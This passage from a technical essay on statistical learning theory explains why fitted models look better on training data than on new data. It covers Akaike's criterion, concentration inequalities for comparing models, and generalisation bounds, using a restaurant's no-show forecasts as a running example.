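If records sometimes repeat, the effect of memorising them depends on how much of the outcome is noise. Let q be the fraction of new bookings that match a stored record, and use squared loss.

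- Suppose that every booking has a 20% chance of a no-show, whatever its record contains. A forecast of 0.2 then has an expected loss of 0.16. A stored 0 has an expected loss of 0.2 and a stored 1 has an expected loss of 0.8. Since one stored outcome in five is a 1, the average is 0.32, so the table raises the population risk by 0.16q on average.
- Suppose instead that the record settles the outcome, perhaps because it contains the caller's name and each caller either always comes or never does. The stored outcomes are then always right, and the table lowers the population risk by 0.16q on average.

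The training risk falls to zero in both cases, so the manager needs other information about the outcomes to tell them apart, such as whether two bookings with the same record ever ended differently. The noisy case is much worse under log loss. With any q above zero, the population log loss is infinite, because the table gives probability zero to outcomes that can happen.

### Why the best fit always looks better than it is

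These reversals follow from minimisation. Let f* be the model in the class with the lowest population risk and f̂ the one with the lowest training risk. On every sample, f̂ has a training risk no higher than that of f* and a population risk no lower. Unless the two models tie on either risk, replacing f* with f̂ therefore lowers the training risk and raises the population risk. The reverse change would improve the predictions, but a procedure that minimises training risk would reject it because it raises the training risk.

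Averaging over all possible samples of size n gives

E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) ≤ E[R(f̂)].

The right-hand inequality holds because no model in the class has a population risk below R(f*). For the left-hand inequality, R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*) on every sample and therefore on average, and E[R̂(f*)] = R(f*) because f* does not depend on the sample. That equality fails for f̂, which does depend on the sample, and this is where Khurgin went wrong in the argument with Chervonenkis.

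Lecture notes from the University of North Carolina (UNC, 2021) describe the comparison between the two ends of the inequality, for a finite family of classification rules, as the "downward bias of training error". The same inequality is important in operations research. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved its left-hand part for decisions under uncertainty in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*. For instance, a haulage company may have to position its trucks in the morning before it knows the day's orders. If it chooses the positions that would have cost least over a sample of possible days, it has "inside information" about those days, and the cost it calculates is too low on average.

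Their proof assumes that every decision has an expected loss and that, for any fixed decision, the average loss over the sample is an unbiased estimate of it. The expected loss doesn't have to vary smoothly with the decision, the decisions can be whole numbers, and the observations don't have to be independent.

Mak and colleagues also use the bias to bound how far a candidate decision is from the best one, without knowing the best one. The average of the sample minima over many independent samples estimates a number at or below the best achievable cost, and the candidate's average cost on fresh data estimates a number at or above it. The difference between these averages estimates an upper bound on the candidate's excess cost. For a learning procedure, the same calculation would require finding the exact empirical risk minimiser on each sample. If the procedure can only get within η of the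 lowest training risk, the left-hand inequality weakens to E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) + η. The right-hand inequality holds for any procedure that returns a model from the class.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the expected sample minimum never falls as the sample grows. The average loss over n + 1 examples equals the mean of the average losses over the n + 1 smaller samples that each leave out one example. Using a single model for all of these smaller samples cannot give a lower mean loss than using the best model for each. The exact values for the fair coin under squared loss follow.

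| Tosses | Expected training risk of the fitted forecast | Best population risk | Expected population risk of the fitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.2475 | 0.25 | 0.2525 |

The bias disappears quickly here because there is only one number to fit, but it may not in harder problems. The numerical experiments in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) include many cases where the bias shrinks slowly and could still be significant in large samples, so a large n alone does not justify ignoring it.

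The inequality holds on average, but a single sample can violate it. If the restaurant's ledger has five no-shows in 20 bookings, the fitted forecast of 0.25 has a training risk of 0.5623, which is higher than the best population risk of 0.5004. But even on this sample, changing the forecast from the true rate of 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the training risk from 0.5697 to 0.5623 and raises the population risk from 0.5004 to 0.5074.

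### The cost of each fitted parameter

For some models, we can also calculate the size of the two changes. Let θ be a list of d parameters, θ* the setting with the lowest population risk and θ̂ the setting with the lowest training risk. Call the model regular if it has a single best setting, the risk is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around that setting, and n is large compared with d. If the model is regular, both risks are roughly quadratic close to θ*, with the same curvature, given by a d × d matrix H, but different lowest points.

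Expand each risk around its own lowest point, where its slope is zero:

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*)

R̂(θ*) − R̂(θ̂) ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*).

The right-hand sides are identical, so moving from the best parameters to the fitted ones raises the population risk by about as much as it lowers the training risk. In the coin example, the two risk curves are exactly quadratic and have the same shape, so both changes were 0.04.

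The typical size depends on how far apart the lowest points are. Let g be the slope of the training risk at θ*. It is an average of n independent terms, one per example, which have mean zero because θ* minimises the population risk. If J is the covariance matrix of one term, g has covariance J/n. The training bowl has its lowest point at θ̂ ≈ θ* − H⁻¹g, so each of the two changes is about ½gᵀH⁻¹g. Its average is

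tr(H⁻¹J)/2n,

where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For log loss, if the class contains the true probabilities, J equals H. Their product H⁻¹J is then the identity matrix, whose trace is d, and the average becomes d/2n.

With 50 parameters and 1,000 examples, fitting therefore lowers the training log loss by about 0.025 and raises the population log loss by about the same amount, both relative to the best parameters. These amounts vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Each parameter contributes 1/(2n) on average, whether or not it is related to the outcome. The restaurant's single forecast has d = 1 and n = 20, which also gives 0.025. The ledger with two no-shows was a somewhat unlucky sample, since both changes were larger than 0.025.

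The approximation can fail badly in small samples. Among samples of ten fair coin tosses, one in 512 is all heads or all tails. The fitted forecast is then 1 or 0, and its population log loss is infinite. This makes the exact average over samples infinite too, even though d/2n is a reasonable guide to most samples.

The formula also fails for most neural networks. Many different parameter settings can produce the same network output, so the risk is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. For a model of yes-or-no outcomes with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, the formula would predict that fitting lowers the training log loss by 1, which is more than the entire log loss of a constant forecast of one half, 0.693. The inequality between the expected risks still applies to exact minimisers of this kind, but the parameter count no longer gives the size of the effect.

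### Akaike's correction

For regular models, the two changes suggest a way to estimate population risk from training risk. On average, the fitted model's training risk is d/2n below the best population risk and its population risk is d/2n above it, so the generalisation gap averages d/n. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed adding this average gap to the training risk, which gives the estimate R̂(θ̂) + d/n. Statisticians usually multiply this estimate by 2n and call the result Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, which equals 2d minus twice the fitted model's log-likelihood on the data.

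*Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* (de Leeuw, 2011), a commentary on Akaike's paper, describes Akaike's criterion as a correction for two biases. A fitted model seems too close to its own data because the fitting minimised that distance, and it does worse on independent data than the best parameters would. De Leeuw regards Akaike's paper as an "ideas paper" with some loose mathematics. Akaike and several students later supplied a rigorous version.

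The criterion is most useful for deciding whether to add parameters. Suppose that k extra parameters lower the best achievable population risk by an amount a. After fitting, the average effects are:

- the training risk falls by a + k/2n;
- the population risk falls by a − k/2n, or rises if this is negative.

So the extra parameters improve predictions on average only if a exceeds k/2n, which is the same as the training risk falling by more than k/n. With 1,000 examples and 50 extra parameters, the training risk must fall by more than 0.05. If the true gain a is 0.01, the training risk falls by 0.035, while the population risk rises by 0.015.

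This is a limited example of the linking premise that the three-step argument lacks. It gives the size of the fall in training risk needed before one should expect any fall in population risk, but only for regular models and only on average. When 50 extra parameters are all useless, training risk falls by 0.025 on average, and the fall would have to be about five standard deviations above that average to pass the threshold. But a single useless parameter passes its own threshold of 1/n about 16% of the time, however large the sample is. This is one reason why AIC does not reliably find the true number of parameters even with unlimited data, as de Leeuw notes. This matters less for prediction, since keeping one useless parameter raises population risk by an amount that shrinks as n grows.

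The correction doesn't always lead to small models either. Akaike applied it to data that the statistician Peter Whittle had analysed with a model that predicts each value in a series from earlier values. Whittle had settled on four earlier values after a sequence of significance tests, whereas AIC selected 65. Akaike took the disagreement as a sign that successive tests can mislead, but the example alone doesn't show which model would have predicted new data better.

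### Forster and Sober on simplicity

In 1994, the philosophers of science Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober applied Akaike's result to an old puzzle about curve fitting. Scientists often prefer a smooth curve that misses some of their data to a complicated one that passes through every point. The complicated curve fits the data better, so this preference has no obvious justification unless nature happens to be simple.

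Forster and Sober distinguish a family's fit to the data in hand from its predictive accuracy, which is the average score its fitted curve gets on new data from the same source, over many repetitions of fitting and scoring. With log-likelihood as the score, this is minus the expected population log loss of the fitted model. Families with more adjustable parameters fit the old data better partly because they fit its noise, and Akaike's term estimates how much to deduct for this. Simplicity then matters as evidence about predictive accuracy, without any assumption about nature. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, recalls that this was a revelation in philosophy of science, where simplicity had seemed an obscure metaphysical notion that took unusual insight to use.

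The sub-family problem is a serious difficulty for this account. Suppose we fit a family with 50 parameters to 1,000 examples, then define a new family that contains only the fitted curve. The new family has the same training risk but no adjustable parameters, so it incurs no penalty under Akaike's criterion and scores 0.05 better than the original family. Since this can be done with any data, following the criterion would always mean choosing the best-fitting curve from the most complicated family available, and simplicity would have no role.

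Forster and Sober reply that the criterion's errors average out to zero for a family chosen independently of the data, but that the error for this one-member family is predictable. Someone who knows that the curve came from a search through a larger family knows that its score is too favourable, and so should not accept it as accurate. The criterion treats f̂ as a model fixed in advance, whose training risk equals its population risk on average.

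This reply seems correct, but it makes the size of the deduction depend on how someone found the curve as well as on the curve itself. Two people could propose the same equation, one from a theory published before the data existed and the other from a search over 50 parameters. The training risk would be a fair estimate of the population risk for the first proposal and about 0.05 too low, on average, for the second. Someone who has only the equation and the data cannot tell which correction to use. It is also unclear how far to take the reply, because an unusually good fit might raise the same suspicion about a simple family that nobody had constructed from the data.

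Some philosophers also object that the number of adjustable parameters depends on the language used to describe a family of curves. The derivation above offers an answer for regular models. The size of the correction is determined by tr(H⁻¹J), which stays the same if one replaces the parameters with any smooth, reversible function of them. Counting parameters is just a convenient way to calculate tr(H⁻¹J) when the model is regular and contains the truth.

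The result also has limited reach because, as Moll, Steel and Montgomery point out in *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, AIC assumes that the same distribution generates the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted. They use a case study from ecology to argue that this assumption is unlikely to hold when predicting future observations. If the distribution shifts, an adjustment that used to raise population risk can even lower it. Lowering the manager's forecast from 0.2 to 0.1 made it worse for the bookings the restaurant was getting at the time. If a new deposit policy then halved the no-show rate to 0.1, the same adjustment would lower the risk on new bookings from 0.3618 to 0.3251.

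## When a sample reveals the effect of one change fixed in advance

The two risks are easiest to connect when someone chooses both the model and the change before seeing the data. Suppose the restaurant manager forecasts 0.1 for every booking and a colleague proposes 0.2. Neither has looked at this year's ledger, and they agree to adopt whichever forecast has the lower average log loss on it.

The true no-show rate is 0.2, so the change lowers population risk by 0.0444. With 20 bookings, the comparison favours the wrong forecast if the ledger has two or fewer no-shows, which happens about 21% of the time. With 200 bookings, the chance of favouring the wrong forecast falls to about 3%. Concentration inequalities bound this chance even when the true no-show rate is unknown.

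### One number for each example

Let f be the model and Tf the changed model. For each example, define the loss difference

Dᵢ = loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − loss(Tf(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which is positive when the change helps. Its expected value is ε = R(f) − R(Tf), the true improvement. Its average over the sample, D̄, equals R̂(f) − R̂(Tf), where R̂ is the average loss on the new sample even though nobody has trained on it. Subtracting gives ε − D̄ = G(f) − G(Tf), the difference in generalisation gaps that the linking premise has to control. So with f and T fixed, the premise is a claim about how far one average falls below its expected value.

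Testing two models on the same cases measures the difference between their risks more precisely than testing each on its own sample. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of new cases and a changed version on 28%, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The change corrects 6% of the answers and spoils 4%. If we tested the two versions on separate samples of 5,000 cases, the original would look at least as good as the changed version about 1.4% of the time. On one shared sample of 5,000, this would happen about four times in a million, because both versions are right or both are wrong on 90% of cases, and those cases cancel out of the difference.

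Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison for tests of language models. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps whenever two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares pairing to having two students sit the same exam instead of exams from different years. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging several answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

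### Hoeffding's inequality

If the Dᵢ are independent and always lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality states that, for any t > 0,

P(D̄ ≤ ε − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²).

When D̄ ≤ 0, the sample shows either no difference or a difference with the wrong sign. If the differences lie between −1 and 1, setting t = ε shows that this has probability at most exp(−nε²/2).

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has a short proof. Applied to this case, it runs as follows:

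1. D̄ ≤ 0 means that the sum of the terms ε − Dᵢ is at least nε. For any λ > 0, this is the same as saying that exp(λ Σ(ε − Dᵢ)) is at least exp(λnε).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expected value divided by that level.
3. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of the exponential is a product of n separate expectations. Each is at most exp(λ²/2) when the differences have a range of width 2.
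4. The chance is therefore at most exp(nλ²/2 − λnε). This is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals exp(−nε²/2).

For an improvement of 0.02, the bound is 0.37 with 5,000 examples and about 0.00005 with 50,000. Solving for n shows that 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² examples are enough to keep the chance below δ, which is about 15,000 for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) arrives at the same 15,000 for estimating a single error rate to within 0.01, and compares it with the 10,000 that a large-sample approximation suggests. (The 15,000 covers errors in one direction only. Covering both would take about 18,400.)

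The same reasoning applies to a procedure that may ignore small improvements. If it may ignore any reduction in R̂ of up to η, we need to bound the probability that D̄ ≤ η. This probability is at most exp(−n(ε − η)²/2) when η is less than ε. With ε = 0.02, η = 0.005 and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.004.

Pairing does little to tighten the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. If both losses lie between 0 and 1, we could apply the inequality to each risk separately and allow each an error of ε/2. The chance of a wrong sign would then be at most 2 exp(−nε²/2), twice the paired bound. The inequality uses only the range of the differences, so it gives the same bound whether a change affects one answer in fifty or all of them.

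### Bernstein's inequality and low variance

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If each Dᵢ has variance at most v and never falls more than b below its expected value, then

P(D̄ ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2v + 2bε/3)).

The proof follows the same steps, with a bound in step 3 that depends on v. The table shows the result for three changes to a classifier. Each lowers the error rate by 0.02, and each comparison uses 5,000 examples.

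| Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Variance | Hoeffding bound | Bernstein bound | Actual chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 6% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.00009 | 0.000004 |
| 2% | none | 0.02 | 0.37 | e⁻³⁷ | e⁻¹⁰¹ |

In the last row, nε² is 2 and the denominator is 0.04 + 0.0136, which gives the exponent of 37. This change never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so its sample average cannot be negative. The comparison fails only if all 5,000 examples miss the affected 2%.

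*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) shows that Bernstein's inequality is stronger than Hoeffding's for deviations of every size if the variance is at most a twelfth of the squared range. For differences between −1 and 1, that limit is one third. For an improvement of only 0.02, Bernstein's is stronger at any variance below about 0.99.

In practice, nobody knows the true variance v. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance, which makes the margin of error slightly larger. Suppose that in 5,000 cases a change corrects 300 wrong answers and makes 200 correct answers wrong. The observed improvement is 0.02 and the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.016, so we can conclude that the true improvement is at least 0.004. Hoeffding's margin is 0.035, which would not rule out that the change does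 harm.

The variance also determines the sample size in ordinary statistical planning. Miller's formula, which uses a normal approximation, gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level. Miller's example uses a difference of 0.03 and a variance of 1/9, which gives about 969 questions. The 1/9 appears to be a mistake, because two scores with variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with variance 1/12. Using 1/12 gives about 727 questions.

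### Errors of order 1/n

The average of n differences, each with variance v, typically varies by about √(v/n) from sample to sample, so a sample cannot reliably reveal an improvement ε much smaller than that. If v stays near 1 however small ε is, the limit is about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples. But v often shrinks with ε. If v is about equal to ε, solving ε = √(ε/n) gives a limit of about 1/n, or 0.0001 with 10,000 examples.

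The next table gives the sample size that keeps the chance of a wrong sign below 5%, for differences between −1 and 1.

| True improvement ε | Hoeffding | Bernstein, if v = ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 82 |
| 0.02 | 15,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 6,000,000 | 8,000 |

Squared loss on a fair coin has this property. Moving the forecast from 0.5 + a to 0.5 raises the loss by a − a² for heads and lowers it by a + a² for tails. The mean and variance of the improvement are both a². More generally, two models with similar forecasts have similar losses on every example. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) uses this in a proof that bounds the variance of a squared-loss difference by the distance between the two predictors.

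For classification, the relation between the variance and the improvement depends on how noisy the answers are. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, describe Massart's noise condition, under which the true probability of "yes" is never too close to one half. Suppose it is never between 0.4 and 0.6. Wherever a classifier disagrees with the best possible one, its probability of error is then at least 0.2 higher. A classifier whose error rate is only ε above the minimum can therefore disagree with the best one on at most 5ε of cases, so the variance of the difference in their losses is at most 5ε. Without such a condition, two classifiers might disagree on half of all cases and still have almost the same expected error, if those cases are close to coin flips. The variance would then be about one half, even though the improvement is close to zero.

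van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, trace the distinction between slow and fast rates to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Fast rates appeared there for the case where some model in the class makes no errors at all. Later conditions relax this, and a common one, the Bernstein condition, requires roughly that the average squared loss difference from the best model be at most a constant times the average difference. A fast rate for the comparison doesn't make the individual risks any easier to estimate. As Bousquet and colleagues point out, the training risk can still approach the population risk at the slower rate of 1/√n while the excess over the best model shrinks faster.

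### Inputs too rare to appear

Suppose a change affects the loss on only a fraction p of inputs. A sample of n examples contains none of these inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is 100,000, this probability is about 90%. Every Dᵢ in such a sample is zero, so the two models have exactly the same average loss.

In a tie like this, minimising average loss on the sample does not favour either model, whereas with a wrong sign it favours the worse one.

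The model with the leap-day defect shows how the chances of each outcome depend on the sample size. It forecasts a 0.9 probability of a no-show for bookings on 29 February, and the change corrects this to 0.2. If the sample includes a single leap-day booking, there is a 20% chance that the party doesn't show up, which makes the defective forecast look better than the corrected one.

| Bookings in sample | Tie | Wrong sign | Right sign |
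|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1,461 | 36.8% | 8.8% | 54.4% |
| 14,610 | below 0.01% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The chance of a wrong sign rises at first as the sample grows, because a small sample rarely contains any leap-day bookings that could produce one. Correcting the forecast depends on the number of leap-day bookings, which is about ten in the largest of these samples, and not on the number of ordinary bookings.

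A sample needs about 3/p examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected input, or three million when p is one in a million. Suppose the change lowers the loss by 1 on each affected input. Bernstein's inequality then guarantees a positive average reduction in loss with 95% probability from about eight million examples, which is reasonably close to the three million actually needed. Hoeffding's inequality would require six trillion.

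Someone who knows which inputs are affected can sample them directly. The manager, for example, could look up 100 past leap-day bookings. This is much harder when nobody knows where the defect is, as is common when testing language models. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that people call a model more often after release than in testing, so a behaviour too rare to appear in tests can still occur in use. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per call would probably not appear in 100,000 test calls, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion calls. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that even tests that imitate real use have limited resolution for sufficiently rare behaviours.

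One response is to measure something more informative than whether the behaviour occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each query elicits the behaviour and extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities. These probabilities give some information even if the behaviour never occurs in testing, but the forecast depends on the extrapolation being right.

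### What the bounds assume

Step 3 of Hoeffding's proof uses independence to turn one expectation into a product of expectations. Without independence, the sample average need not approach the expected value. In the extreme case, 50,000 copies of a single booking provide no more information than the booking itself.

Milder dependence is common. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping makes the standard error about three times what the usual formula gives, so the questions give about as much precision as a ninth as many independent ones. If the same were true of the 50,000 examples above, the bound on a wrong sign would rise from 0.00005 to about 0.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to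 60% too small. Its own method resamples whole questions, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent. Draws without replacement from a finite set are also dependent, but Hoeffding's inequality still holds for them.

Successive tokens in a text are strongly dependent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) handles this by comparing the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding tokens. Given those tokens, the difference has mean zero, so Azuma's inequality can replace Hoeffding's. But the resulting bound is on a different risk, the expected next-token loss in the contexts that occurred, and doesn't directly cover new documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) develops a version that, like Bernstein's inequality, is tighter when the variance is low.

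The bounds also require that extreme losses be impossible or very rare, and log loss has no upper limit. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of new cases, and a change raises its confidence in every answer from 0.99 to 0.999999999. The change lowers the loss by 0.01 on each right answer and raises it by about 16 on each wrong one, so population risk rises by about 0.006. But the change looks like an improvement in the 37% of samples of 1,000 cases that contain no wrong answers. When a change has a large effect on a rare input and a small opposite effect everywhere else, a sample without the rare input can therefore give the wrong sign instead of a tie. If the new confidence were exactly 1, the population risk would be infinite, and the change would still look like an improvement in the same 37% of samples.

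*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) bounds the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. In the notation of *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), a token's probability p becomes (1 − α)p + α/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.01, the loss on any token is at most about 15.4. The difference between two such models' losses on a token could then be anywhere from about −15.4 to 15.4, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 240 times as many examples for that range as for a range from −1 to 1. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed models, and smoothing might change which of the two is better.

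Smoothing is sometimes unnecessary, because a difference in log loss can be bounded even when the losses are not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses confidence adjustments that never change an answer's probability by more than a factor of e, so every Dᵢ lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, where a model with confidence 0.7 was right 60% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a sample of about 570 such questions is enough to keep the chance of getting the sign of the difference wrong below 5%.

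If we know only that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality still limits the chance of a wrong sign to v/(nε²). With v = 1, ε = 0.02 and 50,000 examples, this limit is 0.05, about a thousand times Hoeffding's figure. If the variance is infinite, this bound fails too. Van Erven and colleagues note that several important questions about fast rates for unbounded losses remain unresolved.

The sample must also come from the distribution that defines the population risk. Once the deposit policy has halved the no-show rate, raising the forecast from 0.1 to 0.2 would almost certainly still look like an improvement on 50,000 earlier bookings, and adding more old bookings would only strengthen that wrong conclusion. The same problem arises when people deploy a model on inputs unlike its training data.

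These bounds require f and T to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Standard concentration results therefore do not hold for a model evaluated on its own training data, as Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting*.

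## When the model and the change both depend on the data

A classifier that is right on 90% of new cases has about a 2 in 10⁴⁶ chance of classifying 1,000 randomly drawn cases without an error. If those 1,000 cases are its own training set, a perfect score is unremarkable, because the training procedure chose this classifier for its performance on them. In the three-step argument, the model depends on the sample, and often the change does too, so the bounds for a fixed model and a fixed change no longer apply directly.

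### The difference between two gaps

The identity behind the linking premise holds for any two models f and g, even if both depend on the sample:

R(f) − R(g) = [R̂(f) − R̂(g)] + [G(f) − G(g)].

Let f be the returned model and let g be any model that a permitted change could turn f into. Suppose no such change lowers the training risk by more than η, and that G(f) − G(g) is at most γ for every such g. Then no such change lowers the population risk by more than η + γ. The linking premise is therefore a claim that γ is small.

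The overconfident classifier from earlier is right on all its training cases and 90% of new ones. Let f state a confidence of 0.99 and let g state 0.90. The identity becomes

0.1445 = −0.0953 + 0.2398.

The change increases the training risk, so the model is locally optimal on the training set with η = 0. But γ must be at least 0.2398, which is large enough to allow the improvement of 0.1445 in population risk.

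Even when the generalisation gaps are large, a change can lower training risk and population risk by similar amounts if the gaps before and after it are nearly equal. Suppose the restaurant manager has 1,000 bookings, half by phone and half online. The model stores the exact time and outcome of every phone call, forecasts 0.1 for any call it hasn't stored, and forecasts 0.2 for every online booking. In the ledger, 155 of the 500 online parties didn't show up, and the true rate is 30%. Raising the online forecast to 0.3 lowers the training log loss by 0.0168 and the population log loss by 0.0141. The generalisation gap is 0.156 before the change and 0.158 after it, a difference of 0.0027 before rounding. Nearly all of each gap comes from the memorised phone calls, which the change doesn't affect.

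G(f) − G(g) equals [R(f) − R̂(f)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)]. To bound the two parts separately, we have to show that f is not much worse on new data than on the training data, and that g is not much better. Most published bounds address only the first part.

### Counting the candidates

The simplest way to bound γ is to list in advance every pair (f, g) that could come up. Suppose there are M pairs, and the loss difference on one example always lies between −1 and 1. For each pair, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that G(f) − G(g) exceeds γ to exp(−nγ²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one pair is at most M times as large, which is the union bound. Setting that equal to δ gives

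γ = √(2(ln M + ln(1/δ))/n).

This holds for all M pairs at once, so it holds for whichever pair the training procedure selects.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.011 for a single pair, 0.020 for a thousand pairs and 0.026 for a million, so it stays small when searching a list of ordinary length. However, a network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 11 million and γ is about 21. A γ that large gives no information, because the difference between the gaps cannot exceed 2.

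One remedy is to search a smaller set. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* gives a bound in which ln M is at most P ln(em/P), the usual estimate for choosing P items from a pool of m. Choosing 1,000 items from 100,000 gives about 5,600 instead of 11 million. Because the original language model is not in the smaller set, the bound adds terms for the loss from replacing it with a simpler stand-in.

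The union bound is loose for neural networks because it adds a failure probability for every setting of the parameters, including settings that training would almost never reach. It also counts near-identical networks separately, although the same samples are misleading about all of them.

### Why a short list of corrections is not enough

Calibration arguments involve very simple changes, but counting only those changes is enough only if f was fixed before the sample arrived. In that case, if the only permitted changes are 100 ways of rescaling a confidence, ln M is ln 100, or about 4.6. If training chose f from N possible networks using the same sample, there are 100N pairs of network and rescaling, and ln M is about ln N + 4.6. The rescalings add very little to this total, but they don't reduce the ln N term.

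This is not just an artefact of a loose bound. In the classifier example, the only alternative is 0.90, and the gaps differ by 0.24 however many training cases there are, as long as the classifier gets all of them right and 10% of new ones wrong.

The effect of post-processing depends only on forecast-outcome pairs. For a fixed f, a sample provides independent draws of these pairs, and a few hundred are enough to estimate quite accurately how often answers given with 99% confidence are right. Once f has been fitted to the sample, its pairs no longer represent new cases. The classifier is always right on them, so no post-processing function, however complicated, can recover the 10% error rate on new cases from these pairs.

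A holdout set of m examples solves this problem because f is already fixed when they arrive. With K candidate changes, the bound is

γ = √(2(ln K + ln(1/δ))/m),

which is 0.039 for 100 changes and 10,000 examples, regardless of the size of the network. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make the same point about evaluating a model on a new labelled collection. As long as the choice of model did not depend on that collection, the penalty for the model's complexity drops out and only a Hoeffding term remains.

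This is why recalibrating on held-out data works when the same method fails on the training set. Using held-out data doesn't guarantee calibration, though. Błasiok and colleagues note that the usual recalibration methods lacked a rigorous bound on the calibration error and a justification for the particular functions used. The holdout bound shows that the chosen function is nearly the best in its family, but if the family only rescales confidences, the recalibrated model may still have errors that a more flexible function would remove.

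Holdout sets have drawbacks too. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) states that the expected value of a held-out loss is the population risk of a model trained on the remaining examples. Retraining on all the data then gives a slightly different model from the one tested. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Twenty successive yes-or-no decisions based on the same holdout set can lead to about a million different models, and the K in ln K has to count all of them.

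Using a holdout set has a further limitation for the three-step argument. It can show whether a particular trained model has a defect, but the argument was supposed to let us predict that before measuring it.

In single-pass training, each new batch serves as a small holdout set, since the average loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the current model's population risk. But this estimate applies only to the current model. Showing that no simple change would lower that risk still requires trying the changes on fresh data, or showing that the updates amount to trying them.

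### Measuring the richness of a class

Many classes contain infinitely many models, so ln M is infinite. But on n examples, a class of yes-or-no rules can produce only finitely many patterns of answers. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. When n is larger than d, the number of patterns is at most (en/d)^d, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has

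G ≤ √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Linear rules with 99 features and a constant term have d = 100. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.175, and bounding the difference between two gaps this way roughly doubles it.

*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) explains that the VC dimension of neural networks grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters trained on 50,000 examples is therefore far outside the range where the bound is useful.

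Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual inputs. Assign each of the n inputs a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and find the rule h in the class whose answers, also written as ±1, agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average of the best agreement,

E[max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every generalisation gap in the class is at most this complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For a class containing only one rule and its opposite, the complexity with 50,000 examples is about 0.0036. For a class that can match any pattern of signs, it is 1, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

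In simpler models these methods do supply the linking premise. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, study generalised linear models, a class that includes logistic regression. They use uniform convergence to show that a model with nearly minimal training risk has a population risk not much above that of any comparison model w̄. Besides terms for privacy noise and unfinished optimisation, their margin is

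‖w̄‖(32 + 4√2 √ln(1/δ))L/√n,

where ‖w̄‖ is the length of the comparison model's parameter vector and L limits how steep the loss is. If both are 1, n is 50,000 and δ is 0.05, the margin is 0.19.

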